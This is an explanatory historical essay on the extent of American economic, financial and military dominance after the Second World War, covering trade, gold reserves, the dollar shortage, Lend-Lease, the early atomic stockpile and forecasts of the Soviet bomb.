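*Sources: United Nations and calculations from its figures. The last row excludes Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union.*

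After adjusting for the doubling of prices, world trade in the first half of 1947 was about as large as in 1938, but American exports were 2.5 times as large. The American share of world exports fell from about 31 per cent in the first half of 1946 to 26 per cent in the second, then rose to a third. Finished manufactures grew from half of American exports in 1938 to 60 per cent in early 1947. Some of the goods were gifts, as the United States supplied roughly 70 per cent of the $3.6 billion in goods that UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, gave European countries.

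American buyers needed foreign goods less than before. The United States imported less by volume in 1947 than in 1937, although its factories were producing about 70 per cent more. Its farms had expanded during the war, and its chemical industry now made substitutes for imported rubber and silk. A threat to stop selling to the United States would have had less effect than ten years earlier.

In 1947 the United States had a much larger share of existing merchant ships than of new construction. The British Empire had nearly twice the American tonnage in 1939 and less than half the American tonnage by 1947. But the American fleet was a product of wartime building that had almost stopped. More than a quarter of it lay unused, and British yards were building over half of the new tonnage. By the autumn of 1947 the American government had also approved the sale of 1,074 of its ships to operators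 under foreign flags. Western European governments planned to restore their pre-war fleets by 1951, so a shipowner who disliked American terms in 1947 could expect other choices within a few years.

### Goods that buyers could not get elsewhere

An average share matters less in bargaining than whether a particular buyer can replace a particular good. Dependence on American goods varied a lot between countries. In 1946, not counting free relief, the United States provided 55 per cent of imports in Italy, 31 per cent in France, 25 per cent in the Netherlands and 17 per cent in Britain. Before the war its share had been between 11 and 13 per cent in all four.

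Coal is the clearest case of a small American share that was hard to replace. Europe had been a net exporter of coal before the war, but in 1947 it imported more than 30 million tons from the United States, at about $20 a ton delivered. That was about 6 per cent of the coal available in Europe outside the Soviet Union, but more than half of what the importing countries needed from abroad. Britain had stopped exporting to the Continent, and German exports were at about 40 per cent of their pre-war level. Poland, the main alternative, exported 24.5 million tons, 50 per cent more than before the war, but about 10 million went to the Soviet Union.

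Several countries exported grain, but together they could not meet demand. For the 1947/48 season, the United Nations expected the United States to export 13.7 million tons out of a world total of 29.4 million. Canada would supply 5.7 million, Argentina perhaps 5.6 million and Australia 2 million. Importers needed about 39 million tons to maintain existing rations. With a shortfall of about 10 million tons, a country that lost its American grain could replace it only by outbidding another country that was also short of food.

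Some machinery was even harder to find. European factories made no tractors of 50 horsepower or more. They made generating equipment, but customers had to wait two to five years for it, so power companies looked mainly to the United States. American firms were also the chief source of special-purpose machine tools, with Britain a distant second. European railways needed about 100,000 freight cars from overseas before the winter of 1948–49 and had ordered about half of them, from the United States and Canada. International bodies allocated scarce fats and fertiliser among countries, but not farm machinery, so the American government and manufacturers had more freedom to decide where it went.

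Yet the United States could not supply everything Europe lacked. European steelmakers most needed coking coal, which is made into coke for blast furnaces, and American shipments contained very little of it. Before the war, these steelmakers had bought their coke mainly from Germany and Britain. Germany was also almost the only source of the best silica bricks for lining furnaces. The United States could have covered Europe's expected steel shortage of 7 million tons in 1948 with less than a tenth of its own output, but Europeans needed the Ruhr's mines to get their own mills running again.

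## How much of the world's gold did the United States hold, and who owed it money?

At the end of 1945 the United States held about 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold, meaning the gold that central banks and treasuries keep as reserves. Foreigners who wanted American coal, wheat or machines had to pay in dollars, or in gold that the US Treasury would exchange for dollars at $35 an ounce. The United States had few old debts to collect. Its main financial advantage was its ability to make new loans when hardly anyone else could.

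### The American stock and the world total

The size of the American gold stock is undisputed. It rose from $14.5 billion at the end of 1938 to $22.0 billion at the end of 1940, fell to $20.1 billion by the end of 1945, and reached $24.6 billion by the end of 1949. The world total is much harder to establish, so published estimates of the American share in the 1940s range from just over half to 80 per cent.

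The best world gold totals from December 1945 onwards are in the Federal Reserve's *Supplement to Banking & Monetary Statistics* (1962). It does not estimate earlier totals because many governments had hidden their holdings during the war. For those years, the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks, published estimates in 1945 and revised them in its *Sixteenth Annual Report* (1946). The blog veridelisi has also compiled a series for 1913 to 1945 from old issues of the Federal Reserve Bulletin.

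| End of | American gold | World total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 14.5 | 25.7 | 56% |
| 1940 | 22.0 | about 33 | 67.5% |
| 1941 | 22.7 | 33.5 | 68% |
| 1945 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 60% |
| 1949 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 70% |

*Billions of dollars at $35 an ounce. Sources: Bank for International Settlements (1938, reported gold only); veridelisi (share for 1940); Bank for International Settlements (1941); Federal Reserve (1945 and 1949).*

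Estimates of the U.S. share of the world's gold in 1945 differ mostly because some countries did not report all of their gold. The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Gold Reserves of Central Banks and Governments* (1940) had warned that some countries left gold out of their regular reports or moved it to special funds that operated with some secrecy. In the extreme case, Britain's central bank reported $1 million of gold throughout the war, but at the end of 1945 the British government had nearly $2.5 billion in gold and dollars in a separate account.

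The American share at the end of 1945 therefore depends on which foreign gold one counts:

- With only the gold that countries reported, it was 67 per cent.
- With the Federal Reserve's later estimate of the world total, it was 60 per cent.
- With the Bank for International Settlements' estimate of all unreported gold, made in 1946, it was 53 per cent.

The middle figure is probably the best, because the Federal Reserve's statisticians compiled it with the benefit of hindsight. It leaves out the Soviet Union, the rest of Eastern Europe and mainland China. Nobody outside the Soviet government knew how much gold it had. Each billion dollars of omitted gold would lower the American share by about two percentage points, so the share would fall to half if the omitted countries held $6.9 billion between them, nearly three times Britain's reserves.

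The American share also depends on which gold is counted. Green (1999), in *Central Bank Gold Reserves*, a study for the World Gold Council, writes that around 1950 the United States held 75 per cent of monetary gold and half of all the gold ever mined, which includes jewellery and private hoards. The 75 per cent figure is nearly right for September 1949, when the American share was 74 per cent, excluding the gold that governments had paid into the new International Monetary Fund. The share soon fell, and Green's own table gives the United States only 65 per cent of the world total in 1950.

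I would not trust any table from these years without adding up its entries. Green's world gold total for 1940 is 38,189 tonnes, which would give the United States 51 per cent, but the entries add up to only 28,189 tonnes. The extra 10,000 apparently come from a footnote mark, a small 1, that ran into the British figure and turned 2,390 into 12,390. With the correct total, the United States held 69 per cent. The British figure also dates from 1938, and Britain had spent nearly all its reserves by early 1941. Leaving Britain out raises the American share to 76 per cent.

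By the Federal Reserve's figures, the American share was below 80 per cent on all of these dates. For it to have been 80 per cent in 1949, all other holders, including the Monetary Fund, would have needed to hold $6.1 billion in gold, but they held $10.4 billion.

By any of these measures, the United States had a larger lead in gold than in output. Britain was the nearest rival in 1945, and American gold was worth about eight times Britain's gold and dollars combined. By the end of 1949 the ratio was nearly fifteen to one.

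### Why the share fell during the war

The blog's peak of 67.5 per cent in 1940 is about right for the war years, though the Bank for International Settlements puts the peak in the autumn of 1941. The American share then fell to 66 per cent at the end of 1942, 62 per cent in 1943, 57 per cent in 1944 and 55 per cent in June 1945. If the Bank overestimated foreigners' unreported gold, as the later Federal Reserve total suggests, the fall was smaller, from 68 to about 60 per cent. Either way, the share fell, because the American stock shrank by $2.7 billion between the end of 1941 and the end of 1945.

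The United States lost gold even though it was the world's largest exporter, because it was giving most of its exports away. Until early 1941 Britain and its partners had paid for American supplies in gold and dollars. Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act in March 1941, when British reserves were almost gone, and Lend-Lease shipments soon exceeded commercial exports. The United States still paid cash for many raw materials and for some of its military expenses abroad, particularly in the Far East, so it ran a deficit on its cash trade.

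Newly mined gold also went to other countries. We can separate the two effects with the Bank's figures for the end of 1941 and June 1945. If the United States had kept all its gold while the world total grew as it did, its share would have fallen from 68 to 62 per cent. Its loss of gold lowered the share further, to 55 per cent.

Latin American countries gained a lot of this gold. From 1940 to 1944 their exports exceeded their imports by about $3.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Review of the Month* (1945). Time's *Foreign Trade Hoard of Gold* reported during the war that Brazil's gold holdings had risen from $50 million in December 1940 to $295 million. South Africa, the world's largest gold producer, also added to its reserves, as did neutrals such as Switzerland and Sweden. Britain rebuilt its reserves partly because American soldiers stationed there spent dollars.

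Most of the gold that the United States lost stayed in the country under foreign ownership. Foreign central banks often kept their gold at the Federal Reserve Banks, which set the bars aside under the owner's name, or *earmarked* them. American statistics exclude earmarked gold from the national stock. Earmarked gold grew by $2.1 billion from the end of 1941 to the end of 1945, while net exports of gold came to less than $0.6 billion. The foreign owners could spend this gold only as long as the American government let them.

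### What gold could do at $35 an ounce

President Roosevelt had fixed the price of gold at $35 an ounce in January 1934, up from $20.67. Ten years later the Bretton Woods conference built the new monetary system around the dollar. Monnet (2026), in *Persistence in a Changing World*, explains that only the United States had to convert its currency into gold, and only for foreign monetary authorities. If the Bank of France held $35 million, it could ask for a million ounces, but a French company with the same money could not. Other countries tied their currencies to the dollar and did not have to hold gold.

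The large American gold stock made the promise to exchange dollars for gold believable. At the end of 1945 foreign countries held about $7 billion in official and private dollar balances. The gold stock was nearly three times as large, so the Treasury could have exchanged all those dollars and still had $13 billion in gold left. Foreigners could therefore treat dollars as almost equivalent to gold, which made an American loan more useful than a loan in another currency.

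Gold was also an excellent reserve for its other owners. The Bank for International Settlements noted that gold, unlike a foreign currency, was safe from another government's decision to change its value. A country with gold could buy from anyone without first asking for credit.

The United States had less use for its gold than other countries did. It could make at home most of what it might have bought with $20 billion of gold, and much of the rest of the world had little to sell. The gold earned no interest, and it bought fewer goods over time because its price stayed the same while other prices rose. By the summer of 1946 American wholesale prices were 50 per cent higher than in early 1939, so an ounce of gold bought about a third less. This also hurt foreign buyers, whose reserves bought less.

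The near-monopoly of gold did not give Washington control over other countries' money either. Under the old gold standard, a country that lost gold had to restrict its money supply and often its economy. Monnet finds that central banks partly maintained this link between gold and money after 1945. In 38 countries, gold reserves and banknotes in circulation still rose and fell together, but bank lending had little or no connection with gold. In rich countries, lending grew 6 to 7 percentage points a year faster than currency. A government short of gold could still let its banks finance new factories, as long as it could pay for the imports it needed.

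Gold also constrained American credit only loosely. When the United States lost $1.7 billion of gold in 1950, its banks replaced the lost reserves by selling government bonds to the Federal Reserve, according to the Federal Reserve Bulletin's *The International Movement of Gold and Dollars in 1950* (1951). Gold helped support American lending abroad in the 1940s, but that lending depended mainly on the country's ability to produce more than it used.

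### Old debts, Lend-Lease and investments abroad

In 1945 the United States' existing claims on other countries were modest for a country often described as the world's creditor. The description does fit the gifts and loans it made after the war.

| | Approximate amount | What Washington could expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| First World War loans | $10 billion lent | Almost nothing |
| Lend-Lease | $50 billion supplied | A few per cent, as long-term credits |
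| Private American assets abroad | $15 billion | Income for their private owners |
| Foreigners' dollar balances | $7 billion | Nothing, since Americans owed this money |

The oldest claims dated from the First World War and its aftermath, when the American government lent its allies about $10 billion. Nearly all of them had stopped paying by mid-1934, though Finland was the main exception. Congress responded that year by barring private Americans from lending to governments in default, but the debtors did not resume payment.

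Lend-Lease was about five times as large, at roughly $50 billion, or more than a fifth of American GDP in 1945. Very little of it became debt. The Roosevelt administration wanted to avoid another generation of quarrels over war loans, and the law let the President accept other benefits instead of money. After the war, the United States did not charge its allies for most of what they had used up, but it did ask them to pay for some goods that were still useful or on the way. Britain received $650 million of credit for its settlement and for surplus American property, and France received $720 million. Together these credits equal less than 3 per cent of all Lend-Lease.

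If Lend-Lease had been a normal loan, the United States would have come out of the war with claims worth more than twice its gold. It is doubtful that the country could have collected them, given what had happened to the earlier loans.

American companies and investors also owned roughly $15 billion of assets abroad, such as oilfields, factories and foreign bonds. Foreigners owned about as much in the United States, counting shares and other long-term investments as well as bank balances. Excluding its gold, the country was therefore at most a small net creditor.

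How the gold arrived helps to explain this. The American stock grew by $16 billion between January 1934 and October 1941. The Bank for International Settlements attributed barely $2 billion of the $10 billion that came before the war to a surplus on trade and other current payments. Most of the rest came from foreigners who were repaying debts or moving their savings out of Europe. A Frenchman who moved his savings to New York in 1938 brought gold into the country and received an American bank balance or shares in return. The Treasury had more gold, but the country also owed more to foreigners. When a foreigner repaid a debt, Americans gained gold but no longer held the claim. Neither transaction made the country richer.

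American net foreign wealth in 1945 was about $20 billion, or 9 per cent of a year's GDP, if we count the gold as a foreign asset, as international accounts normally do. Britain in 1914 had net foreign assets worth well over a year's national income. British investors could live partly on the interest and dividends, and the country could import more than it exported year after year. The United States in 1945, by contrast, had a huge export surplus and had to find ways for foreigners to pay for it.

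Foreigners' dollar balances were debts for Americans, but they also gave the United States some power over its creditors. The US Treasury had frozen many foreign assets during the war, and it negotiated their release in 1945 and 1946. In a 1946 settlement, Switzerland agreed to pay the Allies 250 million francs in gold, about $58 million, and to give them half the proceeds from German property in Switzerland, while the United States agreed to release Swiss assets. The Allies also dropped their claims over gold that Switzerland had bought from Germany, so the frozen assets were only part of the pressure on Switzerland.

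### The dollar shortage

From the middle of 1945 to the middle of 1947, Americans sold foreigners $16.7 billion more in goods and services than they bought from them. The quarterly surplus grew from $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 1945 to $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 1947. The United Nations published the American balance of payments, which records each source of the money that financed the surplus.

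| How foreigners covered the American surplus | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American gifts, including relief | 6.0 | 36% |
| American loans and investment | 7.4 | 44% |
| Foreigners' existing dollar assets | 1.9 | 11% |
| Foreign gold | 1.8 | 11% |
| Errors and omissions | −0.4 | −3% |
| Total | 16.7 | 100% |

*Mid-1945 to mid-1947. Source: calculation from the United Nations. Rounded.*

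These figures leave out the American contributions to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in early 1947. The official table counts them as loans and investment, bringing that total to $10.3 billion, but the two institutions had spent little of the money by then.

American gifts and credit thus covered four fifths of the surplus. People spoke of a dollar shortage because other countries earned too few dollars and had to receive them as gifts, borrow them or use up their reserves.

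New gold could not fill the gap, because the world's mines produced only about $945 million of it in 1945, less than a third of the American surplus in the second quarter of 1947 alone. American prices also rose, so loans that governments had arranged at 1945 prices ran out sooner than planned.

Even countries that exported successfully could be short of dollars. Before 1931 a Belgian firm that earned pounds in Britain could exchange them for dollars and buy American machines. After the war most European governments did not allow this. Belgium built up more than 12 billion francs' worth of pounds, guilders and other European currencies but could not use them to cover its even larger trade deficit with the United States in the first nine months of 1947, so it had to sell gold.

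Canada had much the same problem, though the war had not damaged its industry. In 1946 it sold nearly a billion Canadian dollars more to countries outside the dollar area than it bought from them, but it had to finance three quarters of that surplus with its own loans and grants. It needed American dollars to buy from the United States. Canada began 1947 with $1,245 million in reserves. By November it had under $500 million left, and it restricted imports.

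Foreigners used about $1.8 billion of gold and short-term dollar assets to pay for American goods in 1946, and another $2.3 billion in the first half of 1947. They had begun with $20.8 billion, so at the 1947 rate their reserves might have lasted until about the end of 1950. But some countries ran short much sooner.

| | End of 1945 | End of 1947 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,476 | 2,079 | −16% |
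| France | 1,548 | 549 | −65% |
| Switzerland | 1,342 | 1,356 | +1% |
| Argentina | 1,197 | 322 | −73% |
| Sweden | 482 | 105 | −78% |
| Mexico | 294 | 100 | −66% |

*Gold reserves in millions of dollars; the British figures include dollars. Source: Federal Reserve.*

Britain's reserves held up better largely because it was spending its American and Canadian loans. The United Nations thought the shortage could end in the long run only if Americans bought more from abroad. For that to happen, other countries had to produce more, and the United States had to stay prosperous and be willing to accept imports. Lower tariffs might help, but they would do little for a country that needed wheat that winter.

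### Old claims or new credit?

The power to grant new credit was by far the larger advantage. Between the summer of 1944 and June 1946, governments arranged between $11 billion and $12 billion of loans and credits for post-war needs. The United States provided nearly $7 billion, or about 60 per cent. This was only about 3 per cent of its yearly GDP, but many times what it could hope to collect soon on its old claims. Canada came second with $1.6 billion, a little under a quarter of the American amount.

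Other countries then became less able to lend. Canada's trade surplus shrank after 1945, Sweden's turned into a deficit, and Argentina began spending heavily on American imports. By 1947 a government that disliked American loan terms had fewer alternative lenders than in 1945, and less gold to spend while it looked for one.

New credit also gives a lender more bargaining power than old debt. A government that refuses to pay an old debt has already received the goods, so the lender's main threat is to refuse the next loan. Congress tried that in 1934 and failed, because the debtors could manage without American loans. By 1946 many of the same governments needed loans to buy imports, and the lender could still stop deliveries. By the end of March 1946 the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, had paid out only $169 million of its authorised loans, partly because borrowers could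 not get machinery quickly. It had authorised more than $2.1 billion by the end of May.

This power had limits. American firms and farmers wanted foreign customers, so refusing to lend would also have reduced American sales. Some countries had little need for the money. Switzerland had as much gold in 1947 as in 1945 and lent money itself. The Soviet Union received about $400 million of American credit after the war, but it depended much less on imports than Britain did. To estimate what a lender could obtain with a loan, we therefore need to know how long the borrower could go without it.

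## How large was the military margin, including the atomic bomb?

In 1945 the United States had slightly fewer people in uniform than the Soviet Union, but it was building about twice as many combat aircraft and had a far stronger navy. It also had the world's only atomic bombs and kept that monopoly for 49 months. For most of that time it had very few bombs, and in the spring of 1947 it had none ready to use.

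### Soldiers, aircraft and ships

Soviet forces outnumbered American forces by about 700,000, and Britain's 5.1 million were less than half the size of either. Any American lead over the Soviet Union therefore had to come from equipment. Harrison gives the great powers' weapons production for the first eight months of 1945.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
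| Combat aircraft | 37,500 | 19,100 | 9,900 | 46% |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 12,600 | 20,500 | 2,100 | 32% |
| Other guns | 34,000 | 72,000 | 28,000 | 18% |
| Major warships | 1,513 | 11 | 64 | 92% |

*January to August 1945. The shares also count Japan, and Germany up to its surrender. Source: calculation from Harrison's tables.*

The Soviet Union made more of the weapons needed for a land war in Europe than the United States did. Counting aircraft understates the American lead in the air, because the two countries built different kinds. An American B-24 bomber had a range of 5,600 kilometres and a maximum bomb load of 5.8 tonnes. The Pe-2, the most common Soviet bomber, had a range of about 1,300 kilometres and carried at most one tonne. The Soviet Union had one bomber comparable to the American ones, the Pe-8, but built fewer than a hundred.

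Geography helped the United States too. Its newest bomber, the B-29, could attack a target 2,000 miles away and return. Air force planners found, in a study included in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), that the United States or friendly countries controlled every place within that distance of an important American area. A Soviet air force with equally good bombers would have had to seize a base first or send its crews on one-way flights. But the B-29 could reach the main Soviet cities only from bases in Europe and Asia, so the Americans needed other governments' permission to stay there.

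The United States had no close rival at sea. From 1939 to August 1945 it built 73 per cent of the major powers' new warships, nearly eight times as many as Britain. These figures count an aircraft carrier and a small escort vessel as one ship each, so tonnage would be a better measure. The American fleet was probably larger by tonnage than all other navies combined, since the war had destroyed most German, Italian and Japanese ships. The US Navy had 99 aircraft carriers in August 1945, and the Soviet Navy had none.

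This fleet could carry an army to Europe or Asia and keep it supplied. It was much less useful against the Soviet Union, which imported little by sea and already had a large army in central Europe.

The United States then demobilised most of its forces. Their strength fell from a peak of about 12 million to 3 million by mid-1946 and 1.6 million by mid-1947. The number of active naval ships fell from about 6,800 to about 840, though the Navy kept many of the others in reserve. The Soviet Union also demobilised, but less completely. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, put its forces at 11.4 million in May 1945 and 2.9 million in 1948, about twice the American figure that year.

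The difference was greater on the ground in Europe. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002) reports that in 1950 the new NATO alliance had 12 divisions facing an estimated 175 under Soviet leadership. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many Soviet divisions were well below full strength. But no Western government expected to stop a Soviet invasion with the troops it had. After demobilisation, the bomb was the United States' main means of threatening the Soviet Union at short notice.

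### How many bombs?

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count of U.S. nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs each exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (15 to 20 kilotons).

| | Bombs | Built that year | Retired that year | Total force, kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
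| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9,530 |

"Retired" bombs include those that technicians converted into newer models, which explains the large number in 1950. The date of each count within its year is uncertain. Loeber places the nine bombs of 1946 in June, so some of these counts may be for the middle of the year. The 170 bombs counted for 1949 may therefore predate the Soviet test that August.

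The atomic stockpile grew 23-fold between 1947 and 1950, so any statement about what the United States could have done with its monopoly needs a date. The stockpile was smallest in the first two years, when Washington was negotiating over atomic control and the shape of post-war Europe.

### Why fewer were usable

In April 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for about seven complete atomic bombs. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the civilian Commission took over the bomb programme from the army in January and reported on the stockpile to President Truman on 3 April. The report was so secret that it left the number of bombs blank. David Lilienthal, the chairman, told Truman the number aloud, and the President was visibly shocked. Truman then read in the report, "None of these bombs is assembled." The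 civilian teams that had assembled bombs during the war had broken up, and the army had not finished training replacements.

Every bomb in the stockpile was of the type that the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. It was five feet wide and weighed about 10,000 pounds. It worked in three steps:

1. Shaped charges of high explosive around a ball of plutonium all went off at once.
2. The explosion squeezed the plutonium until it was dense enough for a chain reaction.
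3. A small device at the centre, the initiator, released neutrons to start the reaction.

In 1947 the Commission had trouble with each of these components. A naval station in California had produced acceptable explosive charges only after months of failure. Initiators came from temporary wartime facilities in Ohio, which had made a few units on a laboratory scale. The initiators contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about 138 days, so a stock of them did not last. The plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford, Washington, which were in such bad condition that the Commission did not know how long they would keep running.

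A separate plant in Tennessee was producing uranium-235, the other material suitable for bombs, without difficulty. But the only bomb that used it was the very inefficient Hiroshima type, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had not yet proven a design that used it efficiently.

Even the supply of uranium ore was insecure. Most of it came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, whose upper levels were expected to run out during 1947, and the mine might then have to close for a year. In 1946 Britain also insisted on half the ore, though it had no immediate use for it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, argued in vain that American plants might have to shut down.

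Nobody could be sure that all the bombs would work, either. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that small changes in manufacture since the war might together have made them less reliable. The workshops at Sandia Base in New Mexico, which assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts, were a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings and a few newer ones. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Bradbury's wartime predecessor, inspected the workshops that April. Hewlett and Duncan remark that it must have been sobering to see how little lay behind America's reputed power to wage nuclear war.

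Delivering a bomb required an assembly crew, a suitable aircraft and a base within range. A team of about 40 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs, all in one group in New Mexico. Each aircraft could carry one bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

These weaknesses reflect how little effort the United States had put into the bomb since the war more than the limits of what it could do. In the spring of 1948 Los Alamos tested designs in the Pacific that got more bombs out of the same material. By 1949 the Commission had new plants for explosives, initiators, electrical components and final assembly. The country built 4 bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949. A Soviet planner who judged only by the 1947 stockpile would have badly underestimated what the Americans could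 have two years later.

### How many did the air force want?

The air force had made its first estimate of its needs in September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender. Its planners considered the Soviet Union the only other outstanding military power of the next ten years, so they worked out how many bombs it would take to cripple Soviet war industry at the start of a war. The War Department file contains their calculation:

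1. They gave first priority to 15 cities. Ten would need three bombs each, four would need two and one would need a single bomb, for a total of 39.
2. They added 10 bombs for enemy air bases and 10 for cutting off battlefields at points such as the Kiel and Suez canals. That made 59.
3. They expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers in the first attacks, and thought that about three quarters of the bombs from the rest would fall close enough to the target. Combining the two, they estimated that 48 per cent of the bombs would be effective.
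4. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gave a minimum of 123 bombs.

Applying the same method to all 66 cities of strategic importance gave an ideal stock of 466 bombs. Those cities made an estimated 95 per cent of the Soviet Union's aircraft and 97 per cent of its tanks, but only 45 per cent of its steel. The planners admitted that reliable information about the Soviet economy was extremely scarce. Their population figures started from the 1939 census, and they could not tell how far the cities overrun by Germany had recovered.

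Groves replied that the numbers were excessive. He thought the planners had underestimated the damage from each bomb, and that a bomb could make a city useless without flattening it. "Hiroshima no longer exists as a city", he wrote, although the area of total destruction covered only part of it. With one effective bomb per city, the planners' arithmetic gives a minimum of 73 bombs and an ideal of 179.

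Norris argues that American targets for the number of weapons were always arbitrary. The 1945 estimate partly supports him, since changing one assumption cuts the minimum by about two fifths and the ideal by more than half. But it is still a useful measure of what American airmen thought a decisive attack would take before they knew how many bombs they would get. The stockpile did not reach their minimum until 1949, the year the monopoly ended, or their ideal until 1952.

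If 48 per cent of the bombs had been effective, the stockpile of nine in 1946 would have produced about four successful strikes, the 50 in 1948 about 24, and the 170 in 1949 about 82. The 1949 figure is more than twice the number the planners wanted for the 15 main cities.

### Forty-nine months

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days after the Soviet test, an American weather aircraft with special filters picked up radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka peninsula. According to Loeber, a laboratory in California identified the source by working out when each radioactive substance in the dust had formed, which is possible because the substances decay at different rates. If they all formed at the same moment, they came from a bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Even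 then, his Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, for a while preferred to believe that the Soviets had had a laboratory accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

The United States built its first bomb forty-nine months before the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union took longer to match the American arsenal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, estimated that the Soviet Union had 5 bombs in 1950 and about 200 in 1955. On those figures, it took until about 1955 to reach the 170 bombs that the United States had in 1949. The American lead in stockpile had therefore grown to between five and six years by the time the monopoly ended.

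So the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 changed expectations more than it changed military strength. The United States could still do far more damage than it would suffer. But it could no longer assume that its own side would escape atomic attack in a war, and Soviet bombers could reach its European allies much more easily than they could reach New York.

### What the Americans expected

In 1945 the War Department told Truman that the Soviet Union might need four to twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Individual forecasts varied just as much. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of them, including three that Groves made in three months.

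| Forecast made | Forecaster | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952–55, with normal peacetime effort |
| October 1945 | Groves | 1950–65, depending on effort |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960–65, if the work was completely secret |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | perhaps 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
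| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| September 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

*Years calculated from Gordin where the forecaster gave a number of years.*

US intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb hardly changed in three years. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. A CIA estimate dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

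Almost everyone expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, though Vandenberg's first guess was two years too early. Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves knew, as most of the physicists did not, that an Anglo-American trust had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly in the Congo, and he concluded that the Soviets would struggle to find enough. But uranium turned out to be fairly common. Before the war it had few uses and prospectors had rarely looked for it, so the known deposits were a poor guide to how much there was.

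Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he saw the bomb mainly as a problem of building factories. The physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought they could work out the science. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, because shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves mistakenly judged the Soviet economy by what it could manage in normal circumstances, when Stalin was prepared to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

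Forecasters had little evidence to correct their estimates. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and its own agencies kept information from one another. Some agencies also had an interest in what the forecasts said. The air force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured late ones. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, but his government had good reason to bluff.

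Forecasters were also often vague about what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device or owning an arsenal that could reach America, so people who agreed on "five years" could have different events in mind. Some also repeated the same number year after year, so the expected date kept getting later. The forecast the CIA made in 1948 fits this pattern, as mid-1950 was five years after the first American bomb and mid-1953 was about five years after the forecast.

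### Espionage and Stalin's priorities

Soviet agents inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Gordin notes that none of the forecasts explicitly allowed for spying, and that Groves, who knew the most about it, seems to have ignored it.

Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though the figure is uncertain. The spies told Soviet scientists which methods worked and so spared them some expensive mistakes, but they could not supply tonnes of uranium or the factories to process it. If the programme's speed depended mainly on ore and industry, even good information about the design would have saved less time than one might expect. If the spies saved two years, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them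 in about 1951. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would then have been wrong about the Soviet programme only because they left out the spies.

Stalin's other contribution was to make the project an overriding priority in a poor and ruined country. Gordin describes how the government searched Central Asia for uranium, took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, and used captured German specialists, all while much of the population lacked decent food and housing. A government that had to answer to voters might have found this much harder.

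Soviet scientists had also begun work on the physics during the war. The Americans took about three and a half years from the start of their main effort to their first test, and the Soviets took four years from the end of the war. Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States did. An American who in 1945 took the Manhattan Project's schedule as the shortest plausible one would have predicted a Soviet bomb in early 1949, a few months too early.

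### What could the bombs have done to the Soviet Union?

The nine atomic bombs the United States had in 1946 could have done terrible harm to a few Soviet cities but could not have defeated the Soviet Union. Air force planners estimated that each bomb would destroy about four square miles, so nine hits would have destroyed about 36 square miles, roughly a third of the area of Moscow. If only 48 per cent of the bombs had been effective, the stockpile would have destroyed about 17 square miles, roughly as much as the firebombing of Tokyo did in one night. Japan fought on for five months after that raid.

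A better case for the bomb's importance in 1946 rests on oil. American intelligence thought that the area around Baku produced 61 per cent of Soviet crude oil and had a large part of the refineries. A few bombs there might have hurt the Soviet forces far more than the same number on Moscow. But oil wells are spread out and hard to destroy from the air, the army had some fuel in store, and the Americans would have needed a base within range. Bombing Baku would have been a serious blow, but it would probably not have stopped the Soviet army quickly.

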